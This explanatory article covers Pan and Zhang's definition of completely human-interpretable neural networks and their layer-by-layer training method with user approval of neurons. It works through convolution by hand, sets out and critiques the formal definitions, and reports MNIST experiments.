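# Completely human-interpretable neural networks: image classifiers with one recognisable pattern per neuron

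## Neurons, feature maps and the aim of one pattern per neuron

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a class, such as "7" or "bedroom". Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute the class through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the constants in these steps, called weights, until the network classifies most labelled examples correctly. Units called neurons produce the intermediate numbers, which usually mean little to a person. In a completely human-interpretable network, each neuron would respond to one pattern that a person can recognise, such as a red patch or a horizontal line, and a reader could follow the whole path from pixels to class. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, introduced the term "completely human-interpretable model", defined it formally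 and trained two small classifiers to meet the definition.

Both classifiers learned from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has been a standard test since the mid-1990s. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with one digit in the middle. Roughly half the digits come from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students. The exact procedure for preparing the images was lost, but Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed it closely in *Cold Case*, including the step that shrinks every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels. In their tests, a variant of LeNet-5, a 1990s network design, misclassified only about 0.8 per cent of the test digits. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) records the common opinion that MNIST is too easy for current research, so high accuracy on it proves very little. MNIST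 is useful for this subject because people can name the strokes that make up a digit.

### From pixels to a class, by hand

The basic operation is the convolution, which uses a filter, a small grid of weights. The computer lays the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, and records the sum of the products. Then it shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats, until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map. One filter, applied at every position, is one neuron of a convolutional layer, also called a channel.

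Take a filter for vertical lines and two images of 6 by 6 pixels, one of a "1" and one of a horizontal bar:

```
filter         image of a "1"     image of a bar
-1  2 -1       0 0 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
-1  2 -1       0 0 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
-1  2 -1       0 0 1 0 0 0        1 1 1 1 1 1
               0 0 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
               0 0 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
               0 0 1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
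```

The filter fits in four positions across and four down, so each feature map has 4 by 4 values. At the top left of the "1", the stroke lies under the filter's right-hand column, and the sum is −1 −1 −1 = −3. One step to the right, the stroke lies under the middle column, and the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. On the bar, every filter position that touches the line gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0.

```
map for the "1"      map for the bar
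-3  6 -3  0          0 0 0 0
-3  6 -3  0          0 0 0 0
-3  6 -3  0          0 0 0 0
-3  6 -3  0          0 0 0 0
```

The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images*, from Dive into Deep Learning, does the same with an even smaller filter, the pair 1 and −1. On a picture with a dark vertical band, the filter gives 1 along one edge of the band, −1 along the other and 0 elsewhere. Turning the picture on its side makes the feature map zero everywhere.

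The layer then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value with zero and so turns each row of the first map into 0, 6, 0, 0. A network usually adds a constant, the bias, just before the ReLU. Max pooling, the layer's last step, divides the map into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps the largest value in each. The "1" becomes two rows of 6 and 0, which means there is a vertical line somewhere in the left half. The bar becomes four zeros.

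A fully connected layer turns these numbers into one score per class, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up. Suppose the class "1" has a weight of 0.25 on all four values and the class "bar" has only zeros. The image of the "1" then scores 3 for "1" and 0 for "bar". The softmax function converts scores $z$ into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which here gives "1" a probability of 0.95. The usual training loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, about 0.05 in this case. The image of the bar scores 0 for both classes, the probabilities are even and the loss is 0.69. Training consists of nudging all the weights, many thousands of times, in whatever direction lowers the average loss.

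A second neuron with the same filter rotated 90 degrees would handle the bar, but the loss does not specifically reward that filter. Dive into Deep Learning trains a filter to detect edges by supplying the desired feature map as the target. Ten rounds of training bring the random weights to about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the intended 1 and −1. A classifier is trained only on class labels, with no target feature maps for its inner neurons. Any set of filters that leads to the right classes lowers the loss equally well, whether or not a person could name what each filter responds to.

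Real networks stack several such layers. A filter in the second layer runs over all the feature maps of the first layer at once, so it can combine an upright line here with a level line there. The part of the input image that can affect one value in a map is that value's receptive field, and it grows with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from the filter (or pooling) width $k$ and the step size $s$ of each operation:

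$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Pan and Zhang's network for MNIST has ten neurons in its first layer and twenty in its second. All have 5 by 5 filters, and pooling over 2 by 2 blocks follows each layer. If the pooling moves two pixels at a time, as is usual, a value at the end of the first layer depends on a square patch 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 pixels wide, which has room for little more than a piece of stroke. At the end of the second layer the patch is 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 pixels wide and covers most of a digit, enough for a corner or a loop. The whole network has only about 8,500 weights, which is tiny even for its time.

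### The aim

Pan and Zhang begin with a drawing of the kind of network they want, one that classifies a handwritten digit. Its first layer detects edges in different directions, its second layer detects two kinds of corner, and the class follows from the corners. A person could recognise the digit in the same way and point to each pattern in the image. Pan and Zhang's trained networks provide similar examples. One classifies an image as a "2" because it has a sharp corner at the bottom left, a horizontal line along the bottom and a tilted line through the middle. Another, trained on coloured digits, identifies a "blue 1" using one neuron for blue and one for vertical strokes.

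If the aim succeeds, a reader can trace a mistake to its source. When such a network classifies a 4 as a 9, the reader can check whether a neuron missed a stroke or whether the strokes were right and the last layer weighted them badly. The reader can also find right answers reached for bad reasons, which accuracy figures do not reveal. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer classifier for mammograms that has learned to match text, perhaps a doctor's notes or patient IDs left on the training images, which helps in training but fails in the clinic. The paper adds that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and sometimes the sensible decision is not to.

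The wider literature calls this aim disentanglement. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey, describes it as bringing neurons and interpretable concepts closer to a one-to-one match. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a "lamp" neuron, which should be active if and only if the network has found evidence of a lamp. They also want all the information about lamps in that layer to pass through that neuron. A digit classifier with three separate neurons for vertical lines could meet Pan and Zhang's standard, since a person can recognise what each neuron responds to, but it would fail this stricter one because three neurons share one concept.

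### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Most research on understanding classifiers studies the network after training and doesn't change the training itself. It often produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels with the most influence on the answer. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, say such methods are easy to apply to almost any network, but warn that the explanation comes from a separate calculation and may not reflect how the network reached its answer. Pan and Zhang object that an analysis after training can find recognisable patterns only if the network happened to learn some.

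The alternative is to make a network interpretable by design, through its structure or its training. By 2021 several groups had done this for a single layer, usually one near the output, by tying its neurons to concepts that people had labelled. Such a layer can show that the network classified a room as a bedroom because of "bed" and "lamp", but not how it got from pixels to "bed". Rudin and colleagues point out that it often doesn't show how the concepts combine into the answer either. They also explain why nobody had gone beyond a single layer. Labelling every neuron in every layer would require a complete list of concepts, and knowing which belong in early layers (colours, textures) and which in late ones (objects, weather). They considered writing out that hierarchy by hand almost impossible. Pan and Zhang avoid the list by showing a person what the neurons have learned and asking which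 ones make sense, layer by layer.

Researchers disagree about whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. Wan and colleagues warn that building in readability can restrict what a model is able to express. Rudin and colleagues argue that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off and that, in practice, a model people can inspect is easier to improve. A recent physics study seems to support the second view. In *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, Spielman and Zwolak (2026) compared a convolutional network with a "glass-box" model, whose prediction is a sum of separately plotted curves, at sorting solitons, which are solitary waves, in clouds of ultracold atoms. They report that the glass-box model can surpass the network. But the glass-box model had a considerable advantage. Instead of pixels, it received a handful of measurements that physicists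 had already chosen, such as the depth and width of the dip in density, and the test labels came from a classifier that used the same kind of measurements. The result therefore supports using readable models where people already know what to measure, but is weaker evidence about networks that must find their own patterns in raw images.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two approaches. It splits the neurons of a trained network into subunits that each respond to fewer patterns. The subunits' outputs add up exactly to the original neuron's value, so the classifier's answers do not change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists as unsolved whether networks can be trained to be interpretable by default with little loss in performance.

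### Three claims about one neuron

"This neuron is a vertical-line detector" can mean that the neuron responds to vertical lines, that it responds to nothing else, or that the network uses it to recognise vertical lines. People easily confuse these meanings, and the hand-made neuron in the example above shows how much they differ.

The column of sixes in the feature map shows that the filter responds to vertical lines, but it also responds to other patterns. If the horizontal bar is one pixel shorter at each end, the filter gives 1 near both tips, because the outer pixel of the bar falls under the filter's middle column with only one neighbour to cancel it. After pooling, all four values are 1, and the toy classifier gives this short bar a probability of 0.73 of being a "1". A bias of −1 would reduce the response at the tips to 0 and leave 5 along a real stroke, but the filter would still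 respond to a single stray dot. A few well-chosen feature maps would not have shown these side responses, which can be much stranger in ordinarily trained networks. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example of a neuron that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings (such neurons are called polysemantic).

A neuron's response to a pattern also doesn't show that the network uses that response. If the four weights in the last layer were set to zero, the neuron's map would stay the same, but the neuron would no longer affect the answer. Even when the network does use the neuron, it may use it for a different pattern. If the same neuron were in a classifier that only has to tell long bars from short ones, the network would rely on it heavily, but for its response to the tips of the bars rather than to vertical lines.

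These claims need different evidence. To show that a neuron responds to a pattern, one can present the pattern and read the neuron's feature map. To show that it responds to nothing else, one has to search widely for exceptions, and finding none is evidence only about the range searched. To show what the network uses the neuron for, one has to intervene, for instance by switching the neuron off, and see which answers change. Wan and colleagues also rank such interventions above correlations as evidence of cause. According to the Distill article *curve detectors*, which makes related distinctions for neurons that respond to curves, it is fairly easy to show that a strong response reliably indicates a curve. It is more contentious to claim that the curve itself causes the response, that the neuron responds to all sorts of curves, and that it has no second function.

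The evidence on these claims comes from definitions and proofs, controlled training experiments, attacks with deliberately altered images, surveys of ordinary networks, feature maps, images synthesised to excite a neuron, and tests of what people can predict from any of these.

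## Formal definitions of a completely interpretable classifier

Pan and Zhang define interpretability as a relation between two information-processing systems, A and B, where A tries to understand B. In the intended use, A is a person and B is a classifier. They start from the informal definition in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They then replace "understandable" with a distance. Roughly, A understands B if A arrives at nearly the same results as B when given the same image.

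### Agreement within δ

The first definition uses only the outputs. Let $f^{(a)}(x)$ and $f^{(b)}(x)$ be the outputs of the two systems on a sample $x$, and choose a tolerance $\delta > 0$. B is δ-interpretable by A on $x$ if A can take $x$ as an input at all and

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(f^{(a)}(x),\, f^{(b)}(x)\big) < \delta .$$

The second definition adds the intermediate results. On its way to an answer, B produces a sequence $x_0^{(b)} = x,\ x_1^{(b)}, \dots, x_N^{(b)} = f^{(b)}(x)$, where $N$ is the number of results that an observer can see. In a neural network these are the outputs of the layers. B is δ-interpretable by A on $x$ if A has a sequence of results of the same length, ending in its own answer, with

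$$\mathrm{dist}\big(x_i^{(a)},\, x_i^{(b)}\big) < \delta \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, N .$$

This relation is asymmetric, because A may have more steps than B. A person looking at a "4" might notice that the writer was left-handed, and the network needs no counterpart to that thought. But if even one observed step in the network has no human counterpart, the network fails on that image. A simple network can therefore be interpretable to a person without the relation holding in reverse.

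The third definition measures how often this works. If $S_\delta(A,B)$ is the set of samples on which B is δ-interpretable by A, and $\mathcal{X}^{(b)}$ is the set of all B's samples, then

$$u = \frac{|S_\delta(A,B)|}{|\mathcal{X}^{(b)}|},$$

and B is "u-δ interpretable" by A. A completely human-interpretable model is one for which A is the human cognitive system and $u$ is 1, ideally with δ = 0 and otherwise with a small δ. Every result that the network produces on the way to the class then matches a step in some human way of recognising the image.

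The definitions contain two slips, neither of which affects the basic idea. No distance is less than zero, so the definitions can't be satisfied with δ = 0 unless "<" becomes "≤". Pan and Zhang suggest cross-entropy as the distance between class probabilities, but the cross-entropy between a set of probabilities and itself is usually not zero. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.61, so with a small δ a system could fail to be interpretable by an exact copy of itself. Subtracting that minimum, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, solves the problem.

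### A worked example

Suppose the toy classifier that tells a "1" from a horizontal bar has a second neuron, for horizontal lines. A person rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly an image shows a vertical line and a horizontal line, and then how likely it is to be a "1". The network's values are on the same scale, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between them and the person's ratings. The numbers are made up.

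| Image | Person: vertical, horizontal; "1" | Network: vertical, horizontal; "1" | Distance between line values | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright "1" | 1.0, 0.0; 1.0 | 0.95, 0.0; 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long bar | 0.0, 1.0; 0.0 | 0.0, 0.9; 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slanted "1" | 0.8, 0.0; 0.9 | 0.6, 0.1; 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Short bar | 0.0, 1.0; 0.0 | 0.7, 0.9; 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

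With δ = 0.15, the upright "1" and the long bar pass, so $u$ = 2/4 = 0.5. With δ = 0.4, the slanted "1" also passes, so $u$ = 0.75. The short bar fails for both values of δ. The network classifies it correctly, but the vertical-line neuron responds to the tips of the bar, where the person sees no vertical line.

If only the outputs were compared, all four images would pass even at δ = 0.15, and $u$ would be 1. If the line values were compared too, $u$ would also be 1 at δ = 0.9. A high $u$ therefore means little unless it is reported with δ and a list of the values compared.

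### Asking a person instead

The example works only because the person's ratings are made up. Testing a real classifier would require a human process with a value for every step. Pan and Zhang use the digit "4" to explain why this isn't feasible. One person might see an angle like "∠" with an upright stroke crossing it from top to bottom. Another might see an upright stroke and a "+". A third might recognise the digit at a glance, without being aware of any parts. There may be infinitely many such processes, including some that people don't notice in themselves. Nobody knows how to describe the space of these processes, so a computer can't search it for the one that best fits the network. Too little is known about human cognition to write even one of them as formulas, so it is also impossible to pick a human process first and build a network to match it.

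The definition is lenient because it requires only that the network match some process a person could use to recognise the image. The network may match one process for one "4" and a different process for the next. This leniency also makes it practically impossible to prove that a network fails the definition, because that would mean ruling out every process a person could use.

So Pan and Zhang instead show a user the values of one neuron on some samples and ask whether the neuron is associated with a meaningful concept, repeating this for every neuron. The concept may have a name, such as "red" or "head of a dog", or be purely perceptual. They build their training procedure around these answers.

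This test is much weaker. It has no tolerance δ, because the user answers yes or no instead of giving a value to compare with the neuron's. It also has no share $u$, because the user sees only some samples and doesn't count exceptions. The vertical-line neuron in the table would probably pass if none of the displayed images were short bars. The user also approves neurons one at a time, whereas the definition requires a single human process that yields all the intermediate results and the class. A network could detect every stroke correctly and still combine them in a way no person would, such as recognising a "9" mainly by the absence of strokes that other digits have.

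The answers may also be unreliable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers are inclined to see human-like concepts in networks because they want to find them. Their example is a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and became known as the "sentiment neuron". They expect that what it responds to differs systematically from human sentiment, and that the familiar word hides the difference. A user who sees a feature map light up along some vertical strokes and answers "vertical line" could be making the same mistake.

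Pan and Zhang apply δ and $u$ numerically in one case, when they reuse a concept from an earlier dataset. A stored detector for that concept replaces the person, and a new neuron counts as a match if it and the detector agree within δ on a large enough share of the samples. This is easy to compute because the detector and the neuron are both programs. But it measures agreement with a neuron that a user once approved, so any error in that approval carries over.

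### What the definition leaves out

Even if a perfect test of the definition existed, a classifier could pass it without being easy to understand. If an observer cannot see intermediate results, the second definition reduces to the first, which only compares answers. When both systems give only a digit and the person's answers are the correct labels, $u$ is the network's accuracy, so any accurate black box counts as highly interpretable. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that being able to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)", since it does not mean that the user understands what happens inside.

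How interpretable a network is therefore depends mostly on its intermediate results, and the experimenter decides which ones to count. Pan and Zhang treat convolution, ReLU and pooling as one step, so a feature map before pooling needs no human counterpart. Leaving out a step can never lower $u$, so a network can be rated more interpretable just because the experimenter examined fewer of its steps.

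The value of $u$ also depends on which images are in the set. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, makes this point with a similar definition. Under that definition, a function is interpretable to a user if running it and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. Agreement on the training samples does not guarantee agreement on new ones. A complete check needs a table with a row for every possible input. Black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels already need 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, rows. (The paper wrongly puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10<sup>80</sup>.) Black-and-white images the size of MNIST digits need about 10<sup>236</sup>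 rows.

The proposed remedy is to compress each image into a few concepts that contain everything relevant to the class, and to check the table of concept combinations instead. Five yes-or-no concepts need only 32 rows, so a person can check whether they agree with the step from concepts to class in every case. The step from pixels to concepts still has to be checked on samples, however, and a completely human-interpretable network was supposed to make that step understandable.

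The definition also doesn't limit how many neurons there can be. Pan and Zhang's network for MNIST has 30, and its last layer combines 320 values if the filters stay within the edges of the image. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't specify the right number, but suggest that it may depend on how the pieces are organised. Layers could therefore make a network easier to understand, because someone who has understood a corner detector can treat the corner as one unit and forget the strokes that make it up.

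*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes kinds of transparency that the definition mixes together. A model is simulatable if a person can go through every calculation in a reasonable time. The MNIST network needs roughly 470,000 multiplications per image, which would take more than five days of non-stop work at one per second, so it is not simulatable. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Decomposability is the closest to what Pan and Zhang want, but they require a meaning only for the neurons' values, not for the weights between them.

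Weights can be hard to interpret because they depend on which other features the model includes. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes indicators such as old age. Similarly, the weight from a horizontal-line neuron to the class "4" depends on which other neurons feed the last layer. The definition does not cover algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training method and includes proofs that training will reach a unique solution.

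Lipton adds that humans have none of these kinds of transparency. This is awkward for a definition that uses human cognition as its standard, and it is essentially why that standard had to be replaced by a question. Lipton also asks anyone who claims interpretability to give a specific definition of it. Pan and Zhang do so more carefully than most, but they test a different property from the one they define.

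Doshi-Velez and Kim argue for testing interpretability by what people can do with a model. In the most convincing studies, experts carry out their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Cheaper studies give ordinary people a simplified task, such as using an explanation to predict what the model will answer for a new input, whether or not that answer is right. Other studies involve no people and measure a stand-in such as sparsity (how few parts are active or non-zero). These are suitable mainly once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. By this standard, asking a user whether a neuron looks meaningful is a start, but it is close to what they criticise as "you'll know it when you see it". A better test would be whether people who know what each neuron responds to can predict which digits the network will get wrong.

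Few researchers have followed the advice. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 of these contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a study with people. The search terms may have missed some studies, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

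### Changing one concept at a time

Another weakness of judging neurons on a fixed set of images is that features can be correlated. If every "1" in a dataset is blue and no other digit is, a neuron for blue and a neuron for the shape of a "1" will activate on the same images, and a user can't tell them apart. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, offer a definition that uses interventions to separate them.

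In their account, a person and a machine observe the same image, and each turns it into a set of variables. The person's variables are concepts with names, such as colour and shape. Imagine that the person has a knob for each concept and can watch the machine's values while turning it. If turning "colour" changes one value and nothing else does, the person can safely give that value the name "colour". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer. In the simplest case, where the concepts can vary independently, the machine's value $m_j$ has to have the form

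$$m_j = \mu_j\big(h_{\pi(j)},\, n_j\big),$$

where $h_{\pi(j)}$ is the single human concept assigned to it and $n_j$ is random noise. The first condition is that $m_j$ must not change when the person alters other concepts and leaves this one alone. The second is that, on average, $m_j$ must either always rise or always fall as the concept increases. A neuron that responded only to the thickness of a stroke, but strongly to two pixels and weakly to one or three, would meet the first condition and fail the second. Several neurons may share one concept, so three vertical-line neurons would be acceptable here too.

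The knobs make this a stricter test than showing a user some feature maps. Pan and Zhang's coloured digits come fairly close to it because they coloured the digits at random, so colour and shape vary independently. In ordinary photographs, it is harder to change one concept and leave everything else alone.

Interventions can also expose concept leakage, in which a value meant to represent one concept also contains information about something else. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns the shape and size of a white figure on a black background from images in which the figure is always in the centre. When the figure later appears near the corners, a second classifier can predict which corner it is near from the "shape" and "size" values alone, even though those values matched their labels in training. Marconato and colleagues prove that this kind of leakage is impossible if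 their conditions hold.

They also insist that interpretability is relative to a particular person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", while a patient cannot use it. Pan and Zhang write of the human cognitive system in general but then ask a single user. Perfect alignment does not guarantee understanding, because a person may be inattentive or overwhelmed by the amount of information. It is also not strictly necessary, since approximate agreement is usually enough and only the concepts that appear in explanations have to match. These allowances play much the same role as δ and $u$.

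Varying the person's concepts shows how they affect the neurons, but not how the neurons affect the rest of the network. Marconato and colleagues therefore use causal abstraction, which also requires that changing a value inside the network has the same consequences as changing the matching concept in the person's model of the world. A simple experiment along these lines is to switch off a neuron and see which answers change.

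### Whether the concepts have to be human

Rudin, who also led the 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argues that important decisions call for models that are readable from the start. An explanation added afterwards cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which. It may also leave out too much. Rudin shows heatmaps for a photograph of a husky in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looks essentially the same. The heatmaps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

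Rudin suggests that readable models often need not be less accurate, because limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection probably includes a readable one. This is a conjecture that such a model exists, and Rudin accepts that it may be hard to find. The strongest examples also use tables of data with meaningful columns. A three-rule model using age, sex and previous offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information. Images have no such columns, so Rudin says that each field, including computer vision, must define interpretability for itself, and doubts that one definition could suit them all. That counts against using Pan and Zhang's definition everywhere, though the definition could still be sensible for handwritten digits.

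A more basic objection is that a network may use patterns that people have no concept for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks and its use for AI safety, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified in different contexts. This definition does not require that a person can understand the concept, and some concepts may be specific to machines. Hewitt and colleagues support this by describing an experiment in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters, who had not known them before.

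If this is right, a user's "no" may mean either that the neuron responds to a jumble or that it responds to a consistent pattern the user hasn't learned to see. A procedure that keeps only the approved neurons would discard the second kind and lose some accuracy, unless the information leaked into other neurons. Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing new words for such patterns. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might also work, but think it would be too cumbersome to reason with.

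How much this matters depends on the task. Unfamiliar concepts are most likely to be useful when a program outperforms people, as in the chess example. People write digits for other people to read, so strokes and loops should be enough to recognise nearly all of them. MNIST is therefore a favourable place to try for a completely human-interpretable network, but success there would be weak evidence that the same approach would work for medical scans, where a network might pick up a real sign of disease that no doctor has described.

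## Training a digit classifier with a person approving neurons layer by layer

Pan and Zhang train a network one layer at a time, starting from the pixels, and let a user decide which neurons to keep. Training the network once and picking out the readable neurons would be simpler, but they expect a single run to produce too few. Their method therefore alternates between training and questions. For each layer, it goes as follows:

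1. Train this layer and all later layers on the labelled images. Earlier layers stay fixed.
2. Show the user the feature maps of each neuron in this layer on some sample images, and ask whether the neuron matches a meaningful concept.
3. Freeze the weights of every neuron that the user approves.
4. Train the other neurons again, together with the later layers, and ask about them again.
5. Move on to the next layer when the user has approved every neuron, or when a round brings no new approvals.

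The output layer needs no approval, because each of its neurons already stands for a class. The later layers train along with the current layer so that the current layer's neurons learn patterns that help classify the digits. Approved layers stay frozen because each layer builds on the one before it. A second-layer neuron combines first-layer maps, so if the first layer kept changing, a second-layer neuron that the user had approved as a corner detector could turn into something else.

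The number of questions is manageable for a small network. The loop continues only if the user approves at least one neuron in each round, so a layer of $K$ neurons needs at most $K(K+1)/2$ questions. Two layers of 10 and 20 neurons need between 30 and 265 questions in total if the user ends up approving every neuron. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a common classifier for photographs, has 2,048 neurons, so that layer alone could need up to about 2.1 million questions.

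Under the second stopping rule, the algorithm goes on to the next layer if a round brings no new approvals. The rejected neurons stay in the network, where later layers can use them, so the procedure doesn't guarantee a completely human-interpretable model, although the pseudocode lists one as its output. Deleting these neurons would fix this but would probably reduce accuracy, and the procedure doesn't include that step.

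A rejection also gives the training very little information. The user can't explain what is wrong with a neuron, and the "no" doesn't enter the loss. As printed, the algorithm keeps training rejected neurons from their current weights instead of restarting them from new random ones. The only differences are that some of their neighbours are now fixed and the loss discourages copying those neighbours.

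### What the loss rewards

In each round, training minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_s + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_c .$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is the usual cross-entropy. The sparsity term $\mathcal{L}_s$ is low when the neurons in the current layer are mostly silent:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{M\,|\bar{S}|}\sum_{x} \lVert x_i \rVert_1 .$$

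Here $M$ is the number of samples, $|\bar{S}|$ is the number of neurons in layer $i$ that the user hasn't approved, and $\lVert x_i \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in all the layer's feature maps. A faint response all over the image raises the loss at every position, so training favours neurons that respond in a few places. Pan and Zhang hope this makes the patterns easier to tell apart. Approved neurons no longer change, so they only add a constant to the loss.

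Dividing by $|\bar{S}|$ has the side effect of increasing the pressure on each unapproved neuron as fewer remain. In a layer of ten neurons, the pressure on the last unapproved neuron is ten times as strong as the pressure on each neuron at the start, and it may silence that neuron completely.

Training can also lower $\mathcal{L}_s$ without making anything sparser. In the toy classifier with the vertical-line filter, halving the filter's weights turns the sixes in its feature map into threes, and doubling the last layer's weights from 0.25 to 0.5 keeps the score for "1" at 3. The classifier's outputs stay the same, but $\mathcal{L}_s$ halves. The loss doesn't prevent this because it doesn't penalise large weights in later layers.

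The correlation term $\mathcal{L}_c$ pushes unapproved neurons away from the patterns that the network already has. With $S$ for the set of approved neurons, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{1}{|\bar{S}|\,|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\sum_{k \in \bar{S}} \big|\mathrm{Corr}(x_{i,j},\, x_{i,k})\big| ,$$

where Corr is the correlation between two neurons' values over the whole dataset. Suppose an approved neuron has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 on four images. A neuron with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 has a correlation of 0.99 with it and is practically a copy. A neuron with the values 1, 1, 0, 0 has a correlation of 0. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its correlations, so the trick that lowers $\mathcal{L}_s$ doesn't work here.

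The paper appears to reverse the condition for using this formula. It sets $\mathcal{L}_c$ to 0 when $S$ is not empty and applies the formula otherwise. That would mean dividing by zero when $S$ is empty, and switching the term off once the user has approved something, which is when it is needed. The term must be 0 while $S$ is empty and follow the formula afterwards. The pseudocode has a similar error, using "arg max" for a loss that the text minimises.

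Even with the condition corrected, the term only weakly discourages duplicate neurons. It is an average that cannot exceed 1, so it adds at most 0.1 to the loss. If the user has approved one neuron out of ten and one of the other nine copies it exactly, the copy adds about 0.011. The term also compares unapproved neurons only with approved ones, so if two copies of the same detector appear in one round, the user can approve both.

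Low correlation is also an imperfect measure of a good set of concepts. A corner like "∠" contains a horizontal stroke, so a corner detector and a horizontal-line detector in the same layer should be correlated. None of the three terms measures whether a person can recognise a pattern, so recognisability depends entirely on which neurons the user chooses from those that training produces.

### Saving concepts for another dataset

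Colours, textures and lines occur in almost every image dataset, so Pan and Zhang save approved concepts to avoid asking a person about them again. For each approved concept $c$, they train a separate detector $g_c$ to reproduce the approved neuron's values, by minimising the average distance between the detector's output and those values. The detectors form a "concept pool". Pan and Zhang save detectors because storing a whole network for each concept would be wasteful, and networks for different datasets have different structures.

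With a new dataset, the algorithm first compares each unapproved neuron with the pool. If

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{dist}(g_c(x),\, x_{i,j}) < \delta\big] > u ,$$

it approves the neuron without asking the user. The left-hand side is the share of the $M$ samples on which the detector and the neuron agree within $\delta$.

This rule can reject a neuron that detects exactly the right pattern but gives values twice as large, because the distance depends on scale. It can also accept a neuron that never responds. If a curve occurs in 5 per cent of the images, its detector's output is close to zero on the other 95 per cent, and so is the silent neuron's. With $u$ = 0.9, the silent neuron therefore counts as a curve detector. This could well happen, because the sparsity term makes silent neurons more likely. Correlation, which the loss already uses, would be a better measure.

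Pan and Zhang saved the concepts from their coloured digits and reused them on plain MNIST. They don't give $\delta$, $u$ or the number of neurons that matched, so we can't tell whether the pool saved the user any work. Only the detectors for horizontal and vertical lines could have been useful, since plain MNIST has no colours. They also don't explain how they compared feature maps of different sizes. The first layer of the MNIST network produces maps twice as wide and high as those of the network for coloured digits.

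### Coloured digits

The first experiment uses only the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, each randomly coloured red, green or blue. The nine classes are the combinations of digit and colour. The network has one hidden layer of five neurons. Each neuron applies a 5 by 5 filter with a stride of two pixels, followed by ReLU and 2 by 2 pooling. The output layer uses the resulting feature maps to compute a score for each class.

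Pan and Zhang assume that the data contain five ground-truth patterns: red, green, blue, horizontal lines and vertical lines. They show the feature maps of all five neurons on a set of digits and report that each neuron matches one of these patterns.

They compare the network with two others of the same structure, one with no constraints and one with only the sparsity term. The table gives the share of test images each network classifies correctly, along with the results for plain MNIST.

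| Network | Coloured digits | Plain MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Sparsity only | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Sparsity, correlation term and user approval | 0.986 | 0.984 |

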